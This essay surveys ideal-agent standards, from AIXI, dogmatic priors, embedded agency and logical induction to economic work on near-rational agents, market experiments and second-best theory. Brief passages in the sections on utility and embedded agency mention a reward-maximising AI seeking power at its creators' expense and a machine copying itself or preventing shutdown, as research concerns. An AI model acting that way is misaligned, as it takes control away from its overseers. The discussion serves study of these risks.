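aₜ = argmax[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] max[aₜ₊₁] Σ[eₜ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. It multiplies the total reward from now until round m by the probability of the percepts that bring it. Each Σ adds up the results for every percept that might arrive in that round, and each max assumes the agent will then take the best action available. The argmax at the front picks the best action to take now. This is Shannon's method of working backwards, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might do, whereas a chess player assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.

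Suppose that only two environments fit what the agent has seen. In the first, whose program is 10 bits long, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, whose program is 12 bits long, the buttons are reversed. The first environment has four times the weight because its program is two bits shorter, so the agent gives it a probability of 80% and presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the first environment and presses right from then on.

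Perfect chess would need an absurdly large computer, but no finite computer could run AIXI, because it has to consider infinitely many programs and some of them run forever without producing the next percept. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish. According to the wiki Arbital's entry on such impossible machines, researchers use them because they make some relations between agents easy to state and prove things about, not because they think those relations require impossible computing power.

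### What was proved of AIXI and what remains

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights, although another agent may do better in any particular environment. Hutter also proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes, and that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

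These results turned out to be weaker than they looked, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. This matters little for pure prediction, where changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

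They did this with what they call a dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that can keep AIXI in almost any habit, such as always pressing left. The language has a very short program for an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses left, but never gives any reward again once it presses anything else. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and this environment has ten times the weight of all the others together. Pressing right is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09 a round, even if every other environment gave the maximum reward for it. The agent will keep pressing left as long as it expects that to earn more than 0.1 a round. Experience can't correct this, because the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the others until the agent presses something else.

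AIXI can therefore perform very badly at simple tasks. If it receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a rule that predicts only a third of them correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. The prior doesn't have this effect if AIXI considers only the next reward, because later punishment then doesn't influence its choices.

Leike and Hutter also showed that *every* way of behaving is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first forever and gives the second nothing. AIXI's Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish it from an agent that always takes the same action. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence because it depends on the choice of language.

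The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. With this method, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. But Leike and Hutter warn that agents which explore enough to overcome any prior may have to try actions they know are probably disastrous. Limiting AIXI's computing power doesn't solve the problem either. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

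These results considerably weaken the case for AIXI as a universal standard of intelligence, but they weaken the case for analysing agents with unlimited computing power much less. "Prefer simple explanations and maximise reward" sounds like a complete recipe for intelligence, and researchers could prove that it isn't because Hutter had defined it precisely.

### Rewards, death and ignorance

Researchers are still working out what AIXI's formula should mean. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts. One reason is that an agent built to maximise reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

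They require the utility function to be *continuous*, which means roughly that events far enough in the future have little effect on a history's utility. Without continuity, there may be no best way to act. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in round t. The agent should press the button at some point, but it would always do better to wait one more round.

It is harder to decide how to treat programs that stop producing percepts. Most researchers treat this as the agent's death, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that we can equally well treat it as ignorance, since the program has only stopped predicting. The choice can change what the agent does. In their example, rewards are multiplied by 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A safe button gives a reward of 1 each round, for a total value of 1. A risky button gives 2, but each press has a 50%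 chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. If the end of percepts means death, always pressing the risky button is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the agent pessimistically assumes the lowest possible reward of 1 a round from then on, the risky button is worth 4/3.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, but they don't claim to settle which interpretation is right. They also say that the ignorance interpretation is not in itself a reason for pessimism.

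### Putting the agent inside its world

Even with the right utility function, AIXI would be outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running their mind. Nothing that happens in the environment can change how AIXI chooses. A robot running something like AIXI couldn't properly represent that dropping an anvil on its own computer would stop it from thinking.

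AIXI also can't consider the possibility that its world contains another AIXI, because it only considers environments that programs can generate, and no program can do what AIXI does.

Researchers such as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the problem of understanding agents that are part of their world *embedded agency*. Assuming that traders can't be damaged may be harmless in the share model, but AI researchers want to know what a machine will do if it can copy itself, rewrite its own code or prevent people from switching it off. An agent that nothing can alter has no such choices to make, so the idealisation leaves out what they want to study.

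One obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as if one process produced both. Wyeth and Hutter examined this in a simple world where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of the pattern. Correcting the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose the sequences that cause this failure, so it may not matter in practice.

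Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It uses an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs which can consult the same device. An agent with this device can reason about others as powerful as itself. But it still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve itself.

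AIXI also has no uncertainty about unproved mathematics or the result of any calculation, only about which environment it is in. Whether or not rationality requires such omniscience, an engineer needs to know how a machine should reason before it finishes a calculation. Ordinary probability theory offers little help, because it assumes the same omniscience.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a theory of *logical induction* to fill this gap. It treats the probability of a mathematical claim as the price of a share that pays 1 if the claim is true. The prices must prevent any trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited amount from making unlimited profits. Suppose the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 0.20 for a long series of digits that nobody had yet calculated. If the digits have no pattern that a fast method can find, a trader could sell these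 shares and gain about 0.10 on each, on average. The price therefore has to approach 0.10, even though each digit is already fixed.

Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor is computable, but the known method is far too slow to use. The main guarantees for logical inductors describe long-run behavior, with no useful limit on how long that takes. A logical inductor still provides an example of what reasonable uncertainty about mathematics could be, which an agent without such uncertainty can't provide.

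### How the method can go wrong

Proponents of this view list ways it can fail, one of which is that a researcher may assume away the confusing part of a problem. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. If the agent can simulate its successor exactly, it can check what the successor will do. But then the agent has to be larger than its successor, so the researcher learns nothing about how an agent could trust a machine more capable than itself. The article suggests that researchers be suspicious of a paper that was too easy to write, and turn whatever it left out into a new requirement.

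A researcher may also hide the confusion in an undefined term. For example, someone worried about the anvil could add "the expected utility of anything that damages or alters the agent" to AIXI's formula without saying how to calculate it.

The third failure is harder to guard against. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose may go unnoticed. The article defends working on paper partly by arguing that current AI systems couldn't reason freely about changing themselves. In a note, a reader objects that "current" refers to the AI of a decade ago, and that nobody can now say this with confidence. If the reader is right, researchers may be able to run experiments on some questions that they once had to treat as pure theory.

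Critics go further and argue that such work is of little use for understanding systems trained by machine learning. Engineers built language models by training large networks to predict text and then finding out what the networks could do, not by writing down an ideal reasoner and approximating it. This seems to count against the maxim, because people have built machines that do things nobody could have explained how to do even with unlimited computing power.

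Proponents can reply that the maxim is about understanding. They worry about powerful systems that work for reasons nobody knows, and people don't learn how to specify a safe machine by training such a system. This is a good answer to the charge that the questions are pointless, but it doesn't show that answers about AIXI apply to a trained network. The article also suggests that more capable agents may behave more like the ideal, a prediction that needs its own support, such as the argument that capable AI will maximise expected utility.

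*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) tries to connect the ideal directly to training. It extends Solomonoff's method to learning from a collection of separate documents and offers the result as an upper limit on what language models can achieve. The theory implies that training works better when documents are kept separate than when they are joined together, and Young cites a 2024 experiment that found the same. The agreement is encouraging, but engineers already had the result. Young also reports Tom Sterkenburg's objection that no computable approximation can keep any of the ideal method's optimality properties. Young replies that language models still predict remarkably well. This shows that good prediction is possible, but not that the ideal explains it.

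Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines which guarantees still hold when an agent plans with an approximation of the ideal predictor. An approximation with a small average error in training can have large errors in rare environments or after actions that were rare in training, and a planner tends to seek out the cases where its model is too optimistic. If an environment has a weight of 1/1,000 and the agent takes some actions ten times as often in use as in training, the bound on the approximation error can be 10,000 times the average training error. Suwandi proves that the two factors do multiply this way in the worst case. The guarantees hold for any network whose predictions are close enough to the ideal and whose training covered the situations it will meet. Suwandi adds that existing work comparing language models with Solomonoff induction doesn't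 establish that any deployed model's predictions are close enough.

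## Whether nearly ideal agents produce nearly ideal results

Most bridging claims assume that a small departure from the ideal changes the result only a little. Someone who applies the share model to a real market, for example, expects the price to end up near 80 even if traders take up to a minute to read the news and make a few mistakes. They may well be right, but this can't be taken for granted, because in Suwandi's worst case a small error in training permits one 10,000 times larger in use. Economists have found the same problem in markets and games. Whether a small departure has only a small effect depends on what is being measured and on how agents respond to one another.

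### Mistakes that cost the agent almost nothing

A firm that has no production costs and sells 20 − p units at a price of p makes a profit of p(20 − p), which equals 100 − (p − 10)². The best price is therefore 10, which earns the firm 100. If the manager charges 10.1 by mistake, the firm earns 99.99, only 0.01 less, because the profit curve is flat at the top. The loss is the square of the pricing error, so an error ten times as large would lose the firm a hundred times as much.

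The mistake costs the firm's customers about a hundred times what it costs the firm. Their gain, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, falls from 50 to about 49.

In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this fact to argue that slightly irrational firms could noticeably change a whole economy. They called behaviour *near-rational* if the agent loses very little by it compared with the best choice. Suppose that everyone has 1% more money to spend, so the firm now sells 20 − p/1.01 units. An ideal firm raises its price to 10.1 and still sells 10 units. If every firm is ideal, prices rise by 1% and nothing else changes. But a firm that keeps its price at 10 sells about 10.1 units and earns 100.99 instead of 101, a loss of about 0.01%. If every firm does this, output rises by about 1%.

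The argument applies only when the payoff is nearly flat around the best choice, so that small mistakes lose little. Pricing in a perfectly competitive market doesn't meet this condition, because a firm that charges slightly more than its rivals loses all its customers. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* identifies a different mistake that costs competitive firms little, which is to expand hiring and production whenever demand rises. If some fraction of firms do this, changes in demand can again move output.

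When mistakes barely reduce agents' payoffs, we also learn less about their choices from evidence that they are doing well. Suppose an auditor finds that every firm earns at least 99% of its maximum profit. A firm whose best price is 10 might charge 9 or 11 and still earn that 99%. The auditor has therefore shown only that prices are within 10% of the ideal, and anyone predicting prices has to allow for an error of that size.

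### When agents copy or offset one another's mistakes

The firms in that example ignore one another. When agents respond to what others do, a few mistaken agents can change the behaviour of everyone else.

In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so nobody has a reason to pick more than 66.7. If everyone knows this, nobody has a reason to pick more than 44.4, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and then further toward 0. Ideal players with common knowledge that everyone is ideal all choose 0, though real groups seldom do so on their first try.

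Now suppose that in a large group a share q of the players always choose 50, and the rest know this and respond perfectly. If each of the rest chooses x, the average is 50q + (1 − q)x, and x has to be two-thirds of that:

x = ⅔ × [50q + (1 − q)x], which gives x = 100q/(1 + 2q)

When q is 10%, the perfect players choose 8.3 and the average is 12.5. If they had stayed at 0, the average would have been only 5, so most of the departure from 0 comes from the perfect players. Each of them raises her number because the careless players raise the average, and raises it further because the other perfect players raise their numbers too.

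The ideal case is still a fair guide to nearly ideal ones here, because everyone else's choice x approaches 0 as the careless share q does. How good a guide it is depends on the rule. If the target is 99% of the average instead of two-thirds, ideal players still all choose 0, but a careless share of 1% is enough to make everyone else choose about 25.

Economists call choices *strategic complements* when one person doing more of something gives others a reason to do more of it too. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, studied economies that mix "sophisticated" agents with "naive" ones who are worse at forming expectations. They found that when choices are strategic complements, the naive agents have a disproportionately large effect on the outcome. Bomfim and Diebold (1996), in *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic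 Model*, separated the effect of imperfect expectations from that of complementarity. In the classical version of their model, government policy cannot affect output. Small departures from rational expectations alone give policy only a small effect. Adding strategic complementarity magnifies that effect and makes changes in output persist.

The opposite happens when people want to avoid doing what others do. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. Ideal drivers divide equally, and everyone takes 20 minutes. If 200 drivers always take the north road out of habit, 300 of the others join them and 500 go south, so every journey still takes 20 minutes. The other drivers fail to offset the habit only when more than 500 people have it. If 600 do, the other 400 all go south, and the north road takes 22 minutes while the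 south road takes 18.

*Limited rationality and the strategic environment* (Waldman, Cooper and Schneider, 2017) reports that earlier theory and experiments had shown that market outcomes are less likely to match the rational model where choices are complements. A share market can either correct pricing mistakes or amplify them. A careless buyer who offers 90 for a share worth 80 attracts sellers, which pulls the price back towards 80. But careful traders who expect to resell to careless ones may pay more than 80 themselves, which pushes the price further away. The same number of careless traders could therefore leave the price at 80 or start a bubble, so their number alone isn't enough to predict the outcome.

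People often say instead that mistakes cancel out, since some agents guess too high and others too low. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, pointed out that economists often defend rational expectations this way but then build models where each agent's expectations are correct. They found that assuming expectations are correct only on average typically leads to systematically different equilibria. For example, suppose a farmer who expects a price of P grows P²/10 tonnes. If every farmer expects 10, each grows 10 tonnes. If half expect 8 and half expect 12, they grow 6.4 and 14.4 tonnes, which averages 10.4. Their expectations are right on average, but the harvest is 4% larger, so the price will have to adjust.

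### Free information and slightly costly information

In the guessing game, the result at least approaches the ideal one as the mistakes disappear. Sometimes it doesn't.

In the share model, for example, traders won't pay to read the trial result if the price reveals it before they can buy. But if nobody has read the result, the price is 50, and a trader who spends 2 per share to discover good news can buy a share worth 80 for 50. Reading is therefore profitable only when nobody else does it, so the market has no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this for a market in which each trader takes the price as given and information is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it.

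They restored an equilibrium by adding noise. In their model, the number of shares available varies at random, so a trader who sees a high price can't tell whether others have read good news or there are just fewer shares for sale. Informed traders then keep part of their advantage. More traders pay for information until being informed is worth exactly what it costs, and at that point the price reflects the following fraction of the variation in what informed traders know:

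1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of the information, and n is the ratio of the uncertainty about the share that the information removes to the uncertainty it leaves. If n is 1 and e^(2ac) is 1.1, the price reflects 90% of the variation.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. If 30% of traders are informed at first and the standard deviation of the noise then falls to a tenth of its former size, the share of informed traders falls to 3%, but the price still reflects 90%. With less noise, a smaller amount of informed buying is just as visible in the price, so fewer people can profit from being informed. If the noise falls to a tenth again, 0.3% of traders are informed and the price still reflects 90%. At zero noise there is no equilibrium, so a market with very little noise doesn't resemble a market with none, however small the noise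 becomes.

Reducing the cost instead has a much milder effect. If the cost falls to a tenth of its original level and the noise stays the same, nearly everyone is informed and the price reflects about 99% of what informed traders know. People trade little, because those who know the same thing have little reason to trade with one another, but the price is close to the ideal one.

Grossman and Stiglitz argued that even a slight cost and a slight imperfection in information make the traditional theory "untenable", though they also said they wanted to redefine the idea of an efficient market, not destroy it. The second remark is more useful for defending a bridging claim. Their model supports the claim that the price will be near 80 when the news costs very little to read, but not the claim that a market becomes more efficient as its random disturbances disappear.

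### A slight doubt about an opponent

Besides having full information, ideal agents know that everyone else is ideal. A slight doubt about this can have a large effect, even when everyone else is in fact ideal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If two ideal players both know they will play 10,000 rounds, they will defect in the last round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each therefore finishes with 0, when both could have had 10,000 by cooperating throughout. People in experiments commonly cooperate for at least some of the game.

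*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that rational players could do this too. The two players, here called Ruth and Carl, are both rational, but Carl thinks there is a small chance, δ, that Ruth can play only *tit for tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Carl's previous move.

If Ruth ever departs from tit for tat, she gives herself away, and both defect from then on. She gets at most 1.5 in that round and nothing afterwards. If she keeps to it, Carl can't tell which kind of player she is. With n rounds left, he can secure an average of at least δn − 1 by cooperating until she defects, since he gets n if she really is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 if she isn't. When n is large he must therefore be doing well in any equilibrium. By copying his moves, Ruth does almost as well as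 he does. Kreps and colleagues calculate that, for a lone defector's payoff of a and a lone cooperator's payoff of b, she will certainly stick to tit for tat while the number of rounds left is more than:

(2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 1%, this comes to 702. They then keep only the equilibria for which no other equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other. In these, nobody defects until the last 703 rounds, so the players cooperate for at least the first 9,297. The true number of cooperative rounds may well be higher, because the bound is loose. Even if Carl were certain that Ruth was playing tit for tat, the bound would allow for defection in the last 10 rounds, although nobody would actually defect before the last one.

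Ruth and Carl will also cooperate if he knows that she is rational but she isn't sure that he knows. She will play tit for tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he will pretend to be deceived because he gains from it too. The same thing happens if she knows that he knows, but he isn't sure that she does. Kreps and colleagues point out that one could extend this sequence of doubts forever. So long as Ruth's rationality is not common knowledge, it is rational to cooperate until near the end.

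But only some kinds of doubt make cooperation possible. If one player is unsure only about how the other values the results of a single round, and the other has no doubts, both defect in every round. If both have such doubts, they may cooperate, but they may also defect from the start. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of how long the game will last also makes cooperation possible, along with almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. An analyst who knows only that the players are almost ideal can therefore predict very little.

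Whether a doubt is small enough to ignore also depends on the number of rounds. In a ten-round game, play returns to constant defection as the doubt shrinks towards zero, so the ideal case is a good guide to cases close enough to it. With a doubt of 1% and 10,000 rounds, the ideal case is a very poor guide.

### Meeting more of the standard

People who use the ideal agent as a standard similarly assume that someone who can't meet the whole standard should meet as much of it as possible. Lipsey and Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) gave economists a reason to doubt this. When one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer best, and meeting more of them may make things worse.

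The firm that sells 20 − p units can illustrate this if each unit now causes pollution that does 8 worth of harm to the neighbours. Economists would ask for two things, that the firm face competition and that it pay a charge of 8 per unit for the harm. The table gives the total benefit to everyone, which is the value of the goods to the buyers less the harm:

| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
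| No pollution charge | 70 | 40 |
| Charge of 8 per unit | 54 | 72 |

With both reforms, firms sell 12 units and the total is 72. With neither, the monopolist sells 10 units and the total is 70, because restricting output also limits pollution. Competition alone raises sales to 20 units and lowers the total to 40. The charge alone cuts sales to 6 units and the total to 54. A government that could make only one of the reforms would therefore do better to make neither.

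One person's faults can offset each other in the same way. Suppose a trader puts the chance of approval at 90% when the evidence supports 80%, but is so timid that she won't go higher than 10 below what she thinks a share is worth. She will pay up to 80, which is the right limit for a risk-neutral trader. If a friend corrects only her probability, she will stop at 70 and miss good purchases. If she loses her timidity but still misjudges the evidence, she will pay up to 90, which is too much.

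Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the theorem applies to abstract principles as well as to policies, once we reinterpret the mathematics, and that the second-best option need not resemble the closest feasible approximation to the ideal. But in *Assessing ideal theories* (2016) he denied that the theorem generally shows that people are wrong to use an ideal as a long-term target. That seems right, because a government that expects to introduce both reforms can accept a bad year between them.

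Schwarz suggests that the best achievable state may be the closest to the ideal if closeness is measured by things that are valuable in themselves and of which more is always better. In the example above, closeness would then depend on the benefit to buyers and the harm to neighbours, not on how many textbook conditions the market meets. The unreformed monopoly is close to the ideal in both respects, since it sells 10 units and the ideal is 12. This answer preserves the advice to get as close to the ideal as possible but makes it harder to follow, because the government would have to work out the entries in the table before it knew which option was closest.

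*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* is harsher, describing the whole theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The theorem doesn't identify which real reforms would backfire, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who recommends a reform only because the ideal includes it.

### Becoming less incoherent

The standard for belief is a good test of this worry because its benefits can be measured. An agent's degrees of belief are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability. Real people's degrees of belief are not coherent, so it is natural to advise people to make them more so. Daoust (2024) warns that it is still unclear how the mathematical model behind the second best applies to rules about belief. Daoust's *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation* also stresses that there is more than one way to understand approximating an ideal, which matters here.

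Suppose a trader is 60% confident that the regulator will approve a drug and 60% confident that it won't. She will pay 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if the drug is approved and 60 for one that pays 100 if it isn't. If she buys both, she spends 120 and gets back 100, so she is exploitable and loses 20 for certain. Her beliefs are also less accurate than they could be. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors, which is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever way the regulator decides.

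If she lowers both figures to 55%, her sure loss falls to 10 and her inaccuracy to 0.505. At 50% each, she is fully coherent, with no sure loss and an inaccuracy of 0.5. Each step reduces both her sure loss and her inaccuracy, whatever happens to the drug.

But she could also move to 90% for approval and 20% against. Her sure loss would again be 10, so by that measure her coherence would improve as much as it would at 55% each. If the regulator rejected the drug, however, her inaccuracy would rise to 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45, nearly three times what it was before the move.

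Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) that, under suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. In this example, the way that guarantees improvement is to move directly toward the nearest coherent beliefs. Getting closer to the ideal can therefore be worthwhile for someone who will never reach it, which is what defenders of the standard needed to show. But the guarantee covers only some ways of becoming less incoherent, and it doesn't identify the best one. If the evidence supports an 80% chance of approval, the trader should move to 80% for approval and 20% against, although that will make her less accurate if the drug fails. Someone with thousands of connected beliefs may also be unable to work out the nearest coherent set.

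### What an approximation argument has to prove

De Bona and Staffel's result is a good model for other approximation arguments because it specifies the departure from the ideal, the benefit of reducing it and the direction in which to reduce it. An argument about behaviour must also show that if agents depart from the ideal by no more than a certain amount, the outcome changes by no more than a specified amount.

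In the guessing game, the perfect players' choices stay within 1 of the ideal answer only if careless players make up no more than about 1% of the group when the target is two-thirds of the average, or about 0.02% when it is 99% of the average. Nobody could find these limits by studying the careless players alone, since those players are the same in both games. Theorists have also proved error bounds for some AI agents, but a bound can be correct and still too weak to use, as with Suwandi's factor of 10,000.

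The limit also has to hold for all of the target's departures from the ideal together. Grossman and Stiglitz's market behaves well when information gets cheaper but badly when noise disappears while the cost of information stays fixed, so someone who checked only the first change would be overconfident about the second. To defend the claim that a share will trade within 3% of 80, an economist would have to account together for the cost of the news, the delay in reading it, the number of careless traders, and what the careful traders expect the careless ones to do. If that is too hard to derive, the economist can measure how far prices were from the model's figure after past announcements. The measurements would support the claim for markets with a similar mix of traders, but the economist would need to repeat them if the mix changed.

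## Whether competition, learning and stakes make people behave like the ideal agent

Economists would need to repeat those measurements less often if something kept real markets close to the model. Some argue that budgets and trading rules keep them close no matter how badly people choose. Others argue that competition ruins people who choose badly, or that practice and large rewards teach them to choose well.

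### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker showed that people would buy less of a good when its price rose even if they shopped at random. Suppose each shopper has 100 to spend on bread and cheese and is equally likely to pick any combination that uses up the money. If a loaf costs 10, she can buy anything from 0 to 10 loaves, and the average is 5. If it costs 20, she can buy at most 5, and the average is 2.5. The average falls because she can no longer afford the combinations with the most bread.

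The price rise also makes the shoppers poorer, but they would buy less bread on average even if they were compensated for it. If cheese costs 10 throughout, the average basket at the old prices is 5 loaves and 5 cheeses. If everyone now gets 150 to spend, just enough to buy that basket at the new prices, they buy an average of 3.75 loaves instead of 5.

The average shopper in this example looks like someone with a utility function who always spends half her money on each good. Peck (2018) shows that the average shopper looks like someone with a utility function under almost any pattern of random choice between two goods, as long as there are many shoppers and the pattern has an average.

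Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns that a downward-sloping demand curve does not make a market efficient. A shopper who chooses at random spends half her money on cheese, on average, even if she hates it. Becker's result therefore supports using the ideal shopper to predict which way total purchases will move, but not to judge whether people get what they want.

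It also weakens one common argument for the ideal shopper. If random and rational shoppers both buy less when the price rises, a fall in purchases doesn't show that people are rational. A useful test must be one that random shoppers would usually fail. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis, and concludes that the as-if defence of rational choice is weak in several ways.

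### Traders who bid at random

Becker's shoppers take prices as given. According to Econlib, Israel Kirzner objected that a market cannot reach equilibrium if everyone does this, so at least some people must act purposefully. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this by filling a market with computer programs that bid at random.

In a double auction, buyers can make bids and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and anyone can accept the best offer available. In experiments, each buyer is given a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes an early session that Vernon Smith ran with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Supply equalled demand at $2.00, so the theory predicted six trades at that price. People made five trades in the first period, all below $2.00, but over the next four periods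 they came steadily closer to the prediction, although nobody knew anyone else's values or costs.

Gode and Sunder's market had six buying programs and six selling programs, which chose prices at random, up to 200. In one version, they could trade at a loss. In the other, a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it, and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total profit as a percentage of the maximum possible. It averaged 78.3% for the programs that could trade at a loss and 98.7% for those that couldn't. People trading under the same rules achieved 97.6%.

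A small example shows what lowers efficiency. Suppose two buyers value a good at 100 and 60, and two sellers have costs of 40 and 80. The most they can gain is 60, if the first buyer deals with the first seller and the others stay out. If the first buyer deals with the second seller and the second buyer with the first seller, each pair gains 20 and efficiency is 67%. If the first buyer deals with the first seller but the second buyer also deals with the second seller, the second pair loses 20. The constraint on the programs rules out this loss-making trade, and the auction makes the mismatched pairs less common because the highest bid and the lowest ask get priority.

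But the random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical, as Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough*. For example, if there are plenty of sellers and each has a cost of 50, the equilibrium price is 50. Random sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for more, so the average price has to be higher. Cliff and Bruten's programs aimed for a profit margin, adjusted it in response to recent bids and trades, and traded at prices much closer to those of human traders.

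Individual prices vary a great deal even where the average is right. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat report that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that estimated from past trades how likely someone was to accept an offer and chose the offer with the highest expected gain.

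Gjerstad and Shachat also reject the term "market discipline" for the constraint. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because nobody else knows that value. Refusing to trade at a loss is up to the trader, and it is a modest form of rationality. Real people don't always refuse, and Duffy mentions auction experiments in which some bid more than their own known values.

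The experiment seems to show that traders in a simple double auction can get nearly all the available gains by avoiding losses, without maximising anything, but that prices settle down only if traders also learn. Duffy describes a variant that separates the two results. In the original market, buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early, which leaves a narrow range for later prices. Brewer and colleagues prevented this narrowing by replacing every unit as soon as somebody traded it. The random traders' prices then wandered, whereas people still found the equilibrium.

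A study of classroom auctions in the programme for EasyChair's *ZIMI2* (2021) found that neither a learning model nor the random model alone explained how people traded. A mixture of 70% learners and 30% traders who would accept losses explained it well. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, giving some human traders market power consistently moved prices away from equilibrium, but telling everyone the others' values and costs did not. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) varied conditions at random from one period to the next and found that markets came closer to equilibrium when the potential gains from trade were high.

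The largest failures occur when people can buy in order to resell. Suppose a share pays an average dividend of 10 in each of 15 periods and nothing afterwards. It is worth 150 at the start and 10 less after each period. In experiments of this kind, prices among inexperienced traders usually start below that value, rise far above it in the middle and crash near the end, even though the trading rules are those of the double auction that worked so well for Smith. Duffy and Utku Ünver reproduced the bubbles with nearly random programs that gave some weight to the previous period's average price. The double auction therefore supports ideal-agent predictions much less for shares than for goods that people buy to use.

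### Survival of the accurate

Friedman argued in 1953 that competition removes companies that stray far from maximising returns. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) had made a more cautious claim about selection. Alchian argued that a company survives if it makes a profit, whether or not it could have made a larger one. It therefore has to beat only its actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

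Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be later, although none of them planned a route. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes too. In the same way, an economist can predict that a rise in wages will favour companies that use less labour, even if no company changes its methods.

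A long record of success may still be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each pair one player would have been ahead since the first toss. We may therefore learn little about a company's managers from its having lasted a century unless we know how many other companies started.

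Selection can also favour companies that don't maximise profits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about companies whose profits are partly random. A company that maximises the expected value of its owners' dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve. A run of losses eventually uses up that reserve, so a company that hoards cash lasts longer. Blume and Easley had earlier shown that efficient companies can lose out to inefficient ones, because a method's profitability depends on prices, and prices change as companies grow and shrink.

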